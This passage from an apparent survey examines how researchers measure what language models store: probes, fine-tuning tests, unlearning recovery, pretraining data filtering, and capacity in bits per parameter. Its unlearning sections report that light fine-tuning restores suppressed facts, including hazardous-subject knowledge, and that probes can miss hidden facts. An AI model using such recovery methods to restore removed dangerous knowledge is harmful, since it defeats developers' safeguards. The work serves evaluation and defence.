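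Another reply is to train the classifier on some relations and test it on others. Gekhman and colleagues used the same four relations for both, so their classifier could have learned, say, which names sound like record labels. Other studies give mixed evidence on whether such classifiers transfer. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that they generally fail on new tasks. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), a different kind of classifier transferred fairly well between statements about cities and medicines, scoring 0.62 in one direction and 0.82 in the other on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports good transfer among five kinds of truth in Llama 3.3 70B, but classifiers trained on those five kinds missed cases where the model lied to please the user.

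For *Inside-Out*, testing a classifier on a new relation would be inconclusive either way. If the classifier failed, the model might still store those facts in a form that the classifier had not learned to detect. If it succeeded, it might only be detecting some superficial feature that right answers in both relations share.

### Whether the outputs already contain the answer

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that most hidden knowledge can already be read from a model's output probabilities. They asked Qwen3 0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A linear classifier on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964. AUC is the chance that a random valid conclusion scores higher than a random invalid one, much like K but with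 all the questions pooled. A score based only on the relative probabilities of "yes" and "no" reached an AUC of 0.887 with no training.

The small model mostly ranked the conclusions correctly, but it was so biased towards "yes" that it gave that answer even for the conclusions it scored lowest. Moving the cut-off between "yes" and "no" raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%, and giving it four worked examples had almost the same effect. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the classifier outperformed the output score by only 0.008.

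A misplaced cut-off cannot explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because adding the same amount to every answer's score leaves K unchanged. But better external scores, obtained with worked examples or by training on the output probabilities, might have narrowed the gap. The classifier in *Inside-Out* learned from 2,000 labelled questions, while P(True) used none. Villuri and colleagues used logic and maze problems, so we cannot use their figures to estimate how large the gap would be for facts.

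They also tested how much the classifier could learn from the conclusion alone. Without the premises, its AUC fell only from 0.962 to 0.817, so much of its success came from how plausible the conclusions sounded. A similar control for *Inside-Out* would show the model each proposed answer without the question.

When models write longer answers, even simpler clues can predict whether the answers are correct. In another of their experiments, ten visible features such as length and completeness predicted correctness better than the hidden states of a 4-billion-parameter model, with an AUC of 0.947 against 0.818. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for choosing among four sampled answers. On 39 questions, a classifier using hidden states chose a right answer 34 times, and one using only surface features 35 times. Many of the wrong answers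 in that study were incomplete, which is less likely when the answer is a single name, as in *Inside-Out*.

### Hidden knowledge as recall that depends on context

Even if the classifier detects real knowledge, the model may not have had access to that knowledge when it generated its answer. The prompt contains only the question during generation, but it also includes a proposed answer during scoring. The name "Volvo Buses" may trigger recall of facts about that company's vehicles that "Volvo B58" does not. The apparent hidden knowledge would then be ordinary recall with a better cue, as when models did better on WikiProfile's reversed questions once they were given answer options.

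This could fully explain how a model can give its top rank to an answer it never generates. It explains less of the 40% gap, because the P(True) prompt also includes the proposed answer and the classifier still did better. The first result therefore supports the claim that models recognise more than they can recall, and the second supports the claim that their internal states contain information that is lost in their outputs.

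Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) give direct evidence in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* that internal states depend on wording. They trained classifiers to separate true statements from false ones, then added typos, changed the word order or translated the statements. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC on simple statements started at 0.96 or higher and fell as the text became less like ordinary training text. They trained new classifiers on the altered statements, so the fall did not come from applying a classifier to text unlike its own training data. The AUC also fell for exam questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form.

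A single reading from internal states is therefore no more conclusive than a single answer. *Inside-Out* defines knowledge over all wordings of a question, but its experiments used only one wording to limit computation.

### Later tests of the gap

Ye and colleagues came closest to a replication, using OLMo 2 models whose training text they could check. They wrote four-option questions about subjects whose names appeared exactly once in that text. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 54% correctly, while a linear classifier on its hidden states scored 84% at separating correct from incorrect cases. For the 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose to 68% and the classifier's score stayed at 84%. Ye and colleagues conclude that the models store rare facts but often fail to retrieve them, and that retrieval improves with model size.

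They also warn that the two measures are not directly comparable, because guessing scores 25% on the questions but 50% when there are only two classes. The result also depends on the classifier. For the smallest model, the linear classifier did about equally well on common and rare subjects, but another method based on internal states scored 91% on common subjects and 76% on rare ones.

On control questions about events after the models' training, the linear classifier scored only 51% to 64%, so it was not relying just on the form of the questions. However, the researchers had kept only questions that all three models repeatedly got wrong, which makes this set unusual.

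Separating correct from incorrect cases is also weaker evidence of knowledge than ranking answers to one question. A classifier might detect that a model is unsure, and so probably wrong, even if the model's weights don't store the right answer. *Inside-Out* compares answers to the same question partly for this reason. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) takes a more direct approach, using one classifier to predict the right option and another to predict the option the model will choose. The hidden states contained information about both options, and the two often differed.

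Some wrong answers produce internal states much like those of right ones. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that outputs Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace, having learned a strong association between the two. To find such errors, they blocked information about the subject from reaching the end of the prompt and measured how much the output probabilities changed. A large change meant that the wrong answer relied on associations with the subject.

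In Llama 3 8B, standard methods for detecting errors had an AUC of 0.48 to 0.69 on these wrong answers and 0.86 to 0.93 on the others, where 0.5 is chance. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly show whether a model is drawing on stored associations, not whether the answer is true. A high internal score for an answer may therefore mean only that the model links it with the subject.

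### Estimating knowledge before the model answers

Some methods estimate what a model knows without having it answer questions. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, gave models the text "This document describes" followed by a name, such as Napoleon. They averaged the hidden states at the end of the name across three layers about three-quarters of the way through the model. A small classifier called KEEN used this average to predict what share of questions about that subject the model would answer correctly.

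The test of KEEN used subjects from PopQA, with about five questions each. Across six models, KEEN's predictions correlated with actual accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68, compared with at most 0.32 for the subject's Wikipedia page views. A correlation of 0.68 accounts for a little under half of the variation in accuracy between subjects. KEEN could help a developer find subjects that a model has little knowledge about, but it does not show which facts are missing. It is also trained on the model's answers, so it will tend to count facts that the model stores but cannot recall as unknown.

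Other researchers use a model's hidden state at the end of a question to predict whether its answer will be right. According to *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Cencerrado and colleagues predicted this better than chance on trivia but had more difficulty with mathematics. Such predictions may reflect how hard the question is for any model. In *Masked by Consensus* (2026), Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues tested this by predicting one model's success from another model's hidden states. For most of the models they compared, the other model's states worked about as well as the model's own.

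The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions, and this overlap could hide any information specific to one model. On the questions where they differed, a model's own states had an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics. Most of what these classifiers detect therefore seems to be shared by different models, and a small part seems to be specific to what each one has stored. The same comparison would show how much of KEEN's success comes from recognising subjects that most models know well.

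## Further training as a test of what is stored

Researchers can also fine-tune the model by training it further on some correct answers, then test what else it can answer. Unlike using a classifier, this changes the model's weights slightly. Fine-tuning may bring out facts that the model had stored but did not state. It may also teach the model new facts, and a correct answer does not show which happened.

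To tell the two apart, a tester can train the model on one group of facts and ask about another. Suppose a model gives the wrong birth year for 500 people. The tester trains it on the correct years for 400 of them and then asks about the other 100. Knowing one person's birth year doesn't help the model work out another's, so if it now gets most of the 100 right, it probably had those years stored already. In that case, the training removed whatever kept the model from answering, such as an unfamiliar question format or a habit of refusing, for the other 100 people as well.

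This test works only if the two groups are independent. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, show how a hidden link between them can mislead a tester. They invented an animal emblem for each continent and fine-tuned models on the emblems of some places, for example that the emblem of Paris is a crab. A model could then answer that Munich's emblem is also a crab, although no text had stated this, because it had already stored the fact that both cities are in Europe. The models did this best for relations that a linear classifier could easily read from their internal states.

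A comparison model protects against this mistake. It gets the same fine-tuning but had not seen either group of facts beforehand, so its correct answers on the test group must come from guessing or from links between the groups.

### Fine-tuning models to answer questions

The first large closed-book tests of this kind had no such comparison. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) used T5, a family of Google models trained to fill in missing stretches of text. They fine-tuned each model on thousands of questions with answers, then tested it on different questions from the same collection. On TriviaQA, the score rose from 29.1% for the 220-million-parameter model to 50.1% for the 11-billion-parameter model. More pretraining on Wikipedia sentences with names and dates hidden raised the larger model's score to 60.5%.

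Roberts and colleagues took these scores as a measure of how much knowledge the parameters held. But Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, found that many test questions were not really new. In Natural Questions, about a third of them reworded a training question. The test asked "who plays max voice in a goofy movie", for instance, and the training set "who does max voice in a goofy movie". The table compares T5, a smaller model called BART, and a program that finds the most similar training question and copies its answer:

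| Natural Questions | T5 11B | BART | Copying program |
|---|---|---|---|
| All test questions | 36.6% | 26.5% | 26.7% |
| Question also in training set | 77.2% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
| Only the answer in training set | 22.2% | 10.2% | 7.0% |
| Neither in training set | 9.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Given the size of each group, roughly 70% of T5's right answers were to repeated questions. The copying program did as well as BART even though it contained only the training questions.

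The 9.4% in the last row is the best evidence that T5 had stored facts before fine-tuning, but it underestimates how much T5 had stored. T5 may also have stored many of the repeated facts during pretraining, and the answers in the last group are probably rarer, because common answers are more likely to appear somewhere in the training set. Fine-tuning a copy of T5 with random weights would have shown how much of the score came from the training questions alone. Zhong and colleagues used this kind of control when they searched for BERT templates.

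### Known facts and new facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) checked what PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, knew before they fine-tuned it. They asked it each question with 10 different sets of worked examples, and for each set they took the most likely answer and 16 random samples. They counted a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right. By this measure, 36% of the facts were unknown.

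Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model on a mixture of known and unknown facts, and it learned the known ones much faster. When its accuracy on other questions peaked, it had learned most of the known training facts but only a small share of the unknown ones. They conclude that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to use knowledge it already has.

The next table gives accuracy on questions outside the training set. The columns sort these questions by how often the model's most likely answer was right before fine-tuning:

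| Fine-tuning | Always right | Sometimes right | Right only in random samples | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On "sometimes right" facts, stopped at the peak | 98.4% | 69.9% | 12.1% | 1.0% |
| On "never right" facts, stopped at the peak | 95.6% | 52.9% | 6.5% | 0.6% |
| On "never right" facts, 50 passes | 55.8% | 36.6% | 12.2% | 3.2% |

The last column never rose above 3.2%, so fine-tuning helped the model answer almost none of the questions it had failed in 170 attempts. Results in the other columns depended heavily on the training. The choice of training facts alone changed accuracy on the "sometimes right" questions by 17 points. Fifty passes through unknown facts lowered accuracy by about 40 points on the questions the model had always answered correctly. A wrong answer after fine-tuning may therefore be a result of the fine-tuning itself.

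Arbitrary codes are harder to guess than the jobs and places in that study. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, taught Llama 3.1 8B the codes that a medical vocabulary gives to symptoms and other abnormalities, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. The model needed an average of 2.9 passes through the training set to learn a code it had produced at least once in 50 samples before training, and 11.4 to learn one it hadn't. But after 20 passes it had also learned about 70% of the codes it had never produced, so learning a fact in training is weak evidence that the model already stored it, unless the tester also considers how quickly the model learned it.

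They also trained the model on 400 codes from a gene vocabulary and tested it on others. Of 379 test codes that the model had got wrong at first, it later got 22 (5.8%) right at some point. These were mostly codes it had occasionally produced in samples before the training, so it had probably stored them weakly. But of the 43 gene codes it had got right at first, it later got 24 wrong at some point.

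### Facts that developers tried to remove

Unlearning methods are meant to remove specific knowledge from a trained model. If the model then answers wrongly, it may have lost the facts or only stopped stating them. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) used two groups of facts to test which had happened.

The experiments mainly used Llama 3 8B and four sets of multiple-choice questions. One set asked for the years of major 20th-century events, one came from MMLU, one covered hazardous subjects, and one asked when invented people were born, which the researchers first had to teach the model. They split each set into five groups of 157 questions and made the model unlearn all five. Then they fine-tuned it on the answers to four groups and tested it on the fifth. For MMLU, each group covered different academic subjects, so that the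 answers in one group would reveal little about those in another.

They report a recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on the fifth group after fine-tuning, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. For facts from pretraining, the rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods they tried, as long as unlearning had done little harm to the model's other knowledge. With one method, they unlearned the event years so aggressively that accuracy on material the model was supposed to keep fell to 25%, but fine-tuning still brought back most of the years.

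Lucky guesses inflate the recovery rate somewhat. If the original model scored 80% on these four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 70%. After correction for guessing, those scores correspond to knowing 73% and 61% of the answers, so the share of knowledge recovered would still be 83%.

Deeb and Roger used the invented birthdays to check whether the method detects facts only when a model stores them. They fine-tuned a model that had never seen any of the birthdays on four groups, and its best score on the fifth was 31.2%, not far above chance. They also built a model that certainly still held the facts after unlearning. They taught it the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and trained the second half to unlearn the birthdays. Unlearning reduced accuracy to 35%, and fine-tuning on other birthdays brought it back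 to 83%.

Nobody had a version of Llama 3 that had never read about the real events. Some of the recovered answers may come from general knowledge of when things happened, but that is unlikely to make a model answer almost as well as one that never went through unlearning.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) suggests why facts return so easily. In one experiment, researchers asked an unlearned model for the name of an invented author born in Kuwait City. When they supplied the answer up to the name, the model usually completed it correctly. Unlearning had mainly suppressed the usual form of the answer and left the name largely intact. Training on other answers in that form could then restore all the suppressed answers.

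### When the facts do not come back

On the invented birthdays, two of the three unlearning methods had recovery rates below 35%. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, a model that had never seen them would have a rate of about 32%, so the test could barely distinguish these unlearned models from such a model.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that further training can easily undo. Consistent with this, *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) later reported that, in models that process images as well as text, knowledge from fine-tuning collapsed much more quickly under unlearning than knowledge from pretraining. Tests on invented facts may therefore make unlearning methods look more thorough than they are.

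Even a recovery rate at the untaught level would not prove that the facts are gone. Deeb and Roger point out that a method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, so that training on some facts would not bring back the others. They propose a stricter definition: a method has removed a fact only if the weights would be the same had the answer been different. By this definition, a model has lost the year the World Health Organization was founded only if nothing in its weights favours 1948 over 1949, or the reverse.

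Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, found unlearned models that fail this standard. He taught two small models the birth cities of invented people and applied several unlearning methods to 48 of them. For comparison, he retrained each model from the same starting point without those 48 people. Nothing in that training would make the retrained models rank a person's true city especially low. The unlearned models typically gave the true city a probability at least thousands of times lower than the retrained models did. Part of the drop was general damage, since it also affected people whom no model had learned about, but the drop for the 48 was larger. Suppression this strong shows that the weights still hold a trace of the answer. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, also compare unlearned models with one trained without the unwanted facts, and Kaleem cites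 a similar but smaller gap from their work.

Kaleem also compared ways of detecting facts that he had deliberately hidden, again by unlearning only in the upper layers. With direct questions, the models with hidden facts could hardly be distinguished from the retrained ones (AUC 0.51 to 0.58). Fine-tuning on half of the people and testing on the other half gave an AUC of 0.65 to 0.80, and classifiers on hidden states mostly did better.

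The order changed for RMU, a standard unlearning method that disrupts the internal states that unwanted text produces. On the larger model, classifiers scored 0.50 to 0.54, as if the facts were gone, while fine-tuning scored 0.82. For another method, NPO, fine-tuning scored only 0.58 to 0.61 on that model. Kaleem takes this as a sign that the facts were still there, but with 48 people a difference of that size could be due to chance. The RMU result is much clearer and shows that a classifier can miss stored facts that further training brings out.

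### Models that never saw the subject

A developer can also keep knowledge out of a model by leaving it out of the training text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the full dataset and some on a version without documents that might concern biological threats. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents.

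They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. This text was not about the filtered subject, so any improvement on that subject would have to come mostly from knowledge already in the weights. The models trained on filtered data did not improve, but models trained on unfiltered data and then put through circuit breaking, a method that suppresses a subject after pretraining, quickly regained their knowledge. This agrees with what Deeb and Roger found for unlearning. The comparison is unusually well controlled because both kinds of model had the same design and the same amount of pretraining.

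The filtered models could still use facts about the subject when the prompt contained them, so their low closed-book scores were due to missing knowledge rather than trouble understanding the questions. The researchers also had to remove questions that a model could answer without knowing the subject. In the original test, choosing the longest option gave the correct answer to 46% of questions.

### How quickly a model relearns

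O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on text about the filtered subject. Because the text could teach the facts, this measured how hard the subject was to learn, not whether the models had already stored it. During 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens, the filtered models were more resistant to this training than models whose knowledge had been suppressed in nearly every comparison.

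A 2026 study by Rathi and Radford seems to contradict this. Its models that had never read about medicine caught up with unfiltered ones after fine-tuning on less than 0.2% as many tokens as in pretraining, according to *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026). But the fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* came to only 0.06% of pretraining, so both results can be right. The two studies also covered different subjects and used models of different sizes.

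Models learn facts they half know faster than new ones, so fast relearning can suggest that a model had already stored the facts. Deeb and Roger object that this evidence usually lacks a baseline, because nobody knows how long a model without the facts would have taken. Marosi and Antal supply such baselines, and their models learned withheld material surprisingly fast. They trained chess models without any training signal for moves made in check. When they restored the signal, the models reached a set level of skill with less than 1% of the data that a new model needed, or 3% to 8% counting a short warm-up without those moves.

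The rest of the training had given these models most of what they needed to learn the real rule. They needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data to learn an arbitrary rule of equal difficulty, so they were not just faster learners. Marosi and Antal found the same pattern in a 7-billion-parameter text model from which they had withheld the training signal for countries' capitals. That model could still pick up links between countries and cities from other text. Other text doesn't help in this way with a random person's birthday, so learning it quickly is better evidence that the model had already stored it.

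Slow relearning can also mislead. *DETER* (2026) filtered a subject out of the pretraining text and also trained models during pretraining not to learn it. These models were much harder to teach the subject than models trained with filtering alone. A developer can therefore make a model learn a subject more slowly than one that has never read about it, so someone who judges storage by speed cannot tell how much of the delay comes from missing knowledge and how much from resistance to training.

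## Counting stored knowledge in bits

To find out how much a model can store, researchers measure knowledge in bits, the standard unit of information. A percentage score depends on which questions the testers chose, and it gives a fact with two possible answers the same weight as a fact with ten thousand.

### How many bits a fact contains

One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose a company could have been founded in any of 500 years, all equally likely. Someone could find the year with about nine yes-or-no questions, each halving the remaining range. In general, a fact with *T* equally likely values contains log₂ *T* bits, so the founding year contains log₂ 500, or about 8.97 bits.

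When some values are more common than others, a value with probability *p* contains log₂(1/*p*) bits. In LAMA's continent relation, 72% of the places are in Antarctica, so learning that a place is there gives less than half a bit. Learning that a place is on a continent with 1% of the places would give 6.6 bits.

A billion founding years would contain about 9 billion bits and take up about 4.5 billion parameters at 2 bits per parameter. But a fact takes less room if the model's other stored facts make it easier to predict. A band whose first album came out in 1994 probably formed in one of the eight years before that, so a model that has already stored the album's date needs only about 3 more bits for the founding year.

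### Turning a model's loss into bits

Nobody knows how many bits of knowledge real text contains, so Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used invented biographies like those in their earlier experiment on recall. They chose each person's details at random, which makes the content of a biography easy to calculate:

| Detail | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
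| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| Field of study | 100 | 6.64 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Place of work | Follows from the employer | 0 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

The model also has to learn which of 160 million possible names occur. With a million people, this adds about 7 bits per person.

The amount a model has stored follows from its loss, which measures how improbable the model finds the right answers. In bits, the loss on one answer is −log₂ of the probability the model gives it. For *N* facts with *T* equally likely values each, and an average loss of ℓ bits, the model has stored at least

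*N* × (log₂ *T* − ℓ)

bits. If a model gives every correct founding year a probability of 1, its loss is zero and it gets the full 8.97 bits per fact. A probability of one half costs one bit. If the model has only narrowed each year down to the right half-century, it gives the correct year a probability of 1/50 and gets 3.3 bits, although its guesses would be right only 2% of the time. Measuring in bits therefore gives credit for partial knowledge that accuracy mostly misses.

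The formula gives a lower bound because there are *T*ᴺ possible sets of *N* such facts, and a model that can be trained to reproduce any of them perfectly must end up with different weights for each. The weights therefore need at least *N* × log₂ *T* bits. Allen-Zhu and Li prove a version for models that make errors, but it holds only on average over randomly generated sets, because a programmer could build one known set into the model's design without using any parameters.

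The researchers add up the loss only on the words that state facts, such as "October 2, 1996", and ignore phrases like "was born on". This measures how much a model has stored, whether or not it can recall it when asked. When each person's biography always had the same wording, the models still stored almost 2 bits per parameter, although the earlier experiment had shown that models can recall very little from such text. When the wording varied, the models could also recall most of what they had stored.

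### The ceiling of two bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models similar to GPT-2, with 1 million to 500 million parameters, on biographies of 10,000 to 10 million people. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and no model stored more than 2.3. Models learned nearly everything when the biographies contained at most 1.8 bits per parameter. By that rule, a model needs about 30 million parameters to learn the biographies of a million people, which contain about 55 million bits.

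After 100 exposures, the peak was only about 1 bit per parameter. Exposures to a fact can be worded differently, so one pass through a large dataset may include hundreds of exposures to a well-known fact.

The next table converts the losses of capacity that they report under other conditions into approximate bits per parameter:

| Condition | 1,000 exposures | 100 exposures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model and clean data | 2 | 1 |
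| Parameters rounded to 4 bits | 0.7 | – |
| Mixture-of-experts model, counting all parameters | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Seven-eighths of the text is junk | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| Same junk, useful text marked | – | 0.5 |

Developers often round a model's parameters to save memory, which is called quantisation. Rounding from 16 bits to 8 had almost no effect on the stored facts, so these models stored about a quarter of the theoretical maximum of 8 bits per parameter. Rounding to 4 bits removed more than half of the knowledge. But Allen-Zhu and Li tried only one method, which rounds the parameters after training, and they suggest that 4-bit models may need rounding during training.

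A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. One tested model had 32 experts in each layer and used about 9% of its parameters at a time, but it stored only about a quarter less per parameter than a model that uses all its parameters for every token. Storage therefore depends much more on the total number of parameters than on the number used for each token.

Low-quality data reduced stored knowledge the most. In this experiment, seven-eighths of the text described 100 million other people, most of whom appeared at most once. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the model stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as it did without the low-quality data. Even with 1,000 exposures, it stored less than it had with 100 exposures and clean data.

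Junk text that repeated facts about the same 1,000 people did no harm, presumably because the model could learn those facts quickly and using little capacity. Putting a special token in front of every useful biography removed most of the loss in stored knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that website names could do the same in real training text, by letting a model learn which sources are worth memorising.

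*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* repeated the basic experiment in 2025 with models of 1 million to 40 million parameters. Ordinary models and models that run the same layers several times both stored about 2 bits per parameter, so the extra computation did not increase storage capacity.

### Why random strings give a higher figure

In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained models on random strings instead of sentences. Each string had 64 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. A model that has memorised part of a string can help compress it to −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gives the string. The number of bits saved is the amount memorised.

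To find a model's capacity, they trained it on larger and larger sets of strings until the total number of bits it stored stopped rising. A model with 6.9 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 complete strings. The average across models was 3.5 bits per parameter at 16-bit precision. Doubling the precision to 32 bits raised the average only to 3.8.

This is consistent with the lower figure for biographies. Every token in a random string counts as information, but only a few words in a biography do. A model trained on biographies also has to learn sentence patterns, the names of 300 universities, and how to connect each fact with the right person regardless of sentence order. This takes up parameters, but the 2-bit figure doesn't count it.

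Training length may also explain some of the gap. At 2,048 strings per step for a million steps, a model would see each of 36,000 strings about 57,000 times, compared with 1,000 exposures in the biography experiment. Neither study shows how much each difference contributes. The 2-bit figure is more relevant for estimating factual knowledge, while the 3.6-bit figure is closer to how much arbitrary data the weights can hold.

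The figure for random data also varies with the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the same approach on examples with random labels and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured 2.0 bits per parameter for an adapter, a small set of extra parameters trained on top of a finished model. Some of its other runs measured zero because the method counted only strings whose code was shorter than 704 bits, and no string met that limit. Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* assumes 2 to 4 bits per parameter when it links knowledge scores to model size.

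### Facts from real databases

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, counted facts instead of bits. They used a table of 10 million real companies with details such as founding date and legal representative. They defined a model's capacity as the largest number of facts it could learn while getting at least 95% of them right.

Capacity rose in proportion to model size, up to their largest model of 500 million parameters. It also rose with the number of passes through the data, and fitted the curve

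*C* = *C*\* − α × e^(−β*E*)

where *E* is the number of passes, *C*\* is the capacity after unlimited training, and α and β are constants. With fewer than about 35 passes, the model could hardly memorise any facts accurately. The curve levelled off at about 1,000 passes, which matches the number of exposures that Allen-Zhu and Li needed.

Lu and colleagues also found a linear relationship for facts from Wikidata. They estimated that a model would need 1 trillion parameters to store all of Wikidata's roughly 15 billion facts in 100 passes, not counting the parameters in its embedding table, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary.

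That is about 67 parameters per fact, which seems high. Picking one object out of 100 million takes 27 bits, so 27 parameters should be enough at 1 bit per parameter, the figure for 100 exposures. The estimate also extrapolates from models with at most about 300 million such parameters to one more than 3,000 times as large. It is better read as the number of parameters one training method would need than as the minimum needed to store Wikidata.

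### The smallest model that holds every fact

Poor training can make a model's capacity look smaller than it is. In *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) therefore searched for the smallest transformer (the type of network behind modern language models) that could memorise a set of random facts perfectly. They tried many training settings and showed each model every fact up to 40,000 times. Every subject, relation and object was a single token, so the models did not have to learn any sentences.

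They report that the width a one-layer model needs, meaning the length of its vectors, grows only with the logarithm of the number of facts. Going from 45 facts to 49,920 raised it from about 3 to 19. They conclude that language models may be able to store far more than earlier experiments suggested. But the growth in width leaves out most of the parameters:

| Facts | Width | Share of parameters in the embedding table | Bits per parameter outside the table | Bits per parameter overall |
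|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 3.3 | 25% | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| 780 | 9.0 | 68% | 5.7 | 1.80 |
| 6,240 | 14.3 | 92% | 25.7 | 2.11 |
| 49,920 | 19.0 | 99% | 151.6 | 2.18 |

A parameter stored in 16 or 32 bits cannot hold 151 bits of information, so most of the knowledge in the largest model must be in its embedding table, which grows with every new subject or object. When Basareh and colleagues count all the parameters, including the embedding table, capacity levels off at 2.0 to 2.2 bits per parameter, close to the result for biographies.

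In another experiment, they kept the number of facts at 9,216 but reduced the vocabulary from 9,217 tokens to 192, which left far less room in the table. The rest of the model had to grow to make up for this, and the width needed rose from 6 to 45. Their figures work out to about 2.2 bits per parameter with the large vocabulary and 1.8 with the small one.

These models stayed far below 3.6 bits even after up to 40,000 exposures, so longer training alone probably does not explain the result for random strings. However, when Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, as they say earlier studies did, models needed to be much wider to memorise the same facts.

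### What changes in a real model

Lu and colleagues found that learning facts in both directions (for example, that Ann is Bob's sister and that Bob is Ann's sibling) was as hard for models as learning the same number of unrelated facts, even though the second fact follows from the first. The same was true of facts that could be derived from two others, such as the difference between two companies' longitudes. Models did save space on closely related details of one company, such as its type and the code for that type.

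Basareh and colleagues did find savings for two-way facts and for facts that followed from two others when they ran their full search over training settings, but not with limited tuning. This may explain why the studies differ. It is unclear which result better reflects how large models behave, because training a large chatbot hundreds of times to find the settings that store facts most compactly would be too expensive. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) raises a similar question about whether a model might store a fact more than once when it appears in several formats or languages.

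Some real facts are also partly predictable. Models trained by Lu and colleagues could sometimes give the longitude of a company that was not in their training data, because its name included a region. Storing such a fact takes fewer bits than the number of possible longitudes suggests.

A chatbot has less room for facts because its parameters also have to support language and reasoning. When Lu and colleagues trained models to classify reviews or judge whether one sentence followed from another, the models memorised fewer facts. Morris and colleagues found a related effect in models trained on ordinary web text. Once the text contained more information than a model could hold, the model memorised less about individual passages and learned more about general patterns.

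Real models are trained on far more data than they can store. Morris and colleagues give the example of an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. Even at 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store only about 0.002 bits per token, so it has to discard nearly all the details.

A model can have enough capacity to store a set of facts and still not learn them. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-million-parameter model on web text mixed with 320,000 invented biographies, which made up 20% of the tokens. Each biography appeared about 3,000 times in training, but the model could state almost none of the facts. If these biographies were about as detailed as those of Allen-Zhu and Li, they contained some 15 million bits, roughly a tenth of what the model could hold at 2 bits per parameter.

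Gu and colleagues compare training to packing a knapsack with the most valuable items first. Training reduces the average loss, so a model with limited capacity stores what reduces the loss most per bit. Learning patterns that recur across web text may reduce it more than learning one person's birth date. Biographical facts become worth storing when the model is larger or biographies make up more of the text, and the change can be sudden. A 410-million-parameter model trained on a larger set of biographies learned almost nothing when they made up 30% of the text, but got 80% of the facts right at 40%. The amount of knowledge a model stores from real training data therefore depends on how often facts appear in it, as well as on the model's size.

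### Whether Wikipedia and textbooks fit in 7 billion parameters

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li believe this is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. They put Wikipedia at 4.5 billion words and textbooks at 16 billion, assuming at most 100,000 distinct books of 160,000 words each. They do not measure how many bits of knowledge these 20.5 billion words contain.

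The claim therefore requires an average of less than 0.68 bits of knowledge per word. Their own biographies offer a rough comparison. The example they print has 54 words and contains 47.6 bits, or 0.88 per word, even though it spends nine words on "She received mentorship and guidance from faculty members at" before naming a university. The table shows how much the answer depends on this density:

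| Bits per word | Wikipedia | Wikipedia and textbooks | Parameters needed for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 billion bits | 10.3 billion bits | 5.1 billion |
| 0.88 | 4.0 billion bits | 18.1 billion bits | 9.0 billion |
| 2 | 9.0 billion bits | 41 billion bits | 20.5 billion |

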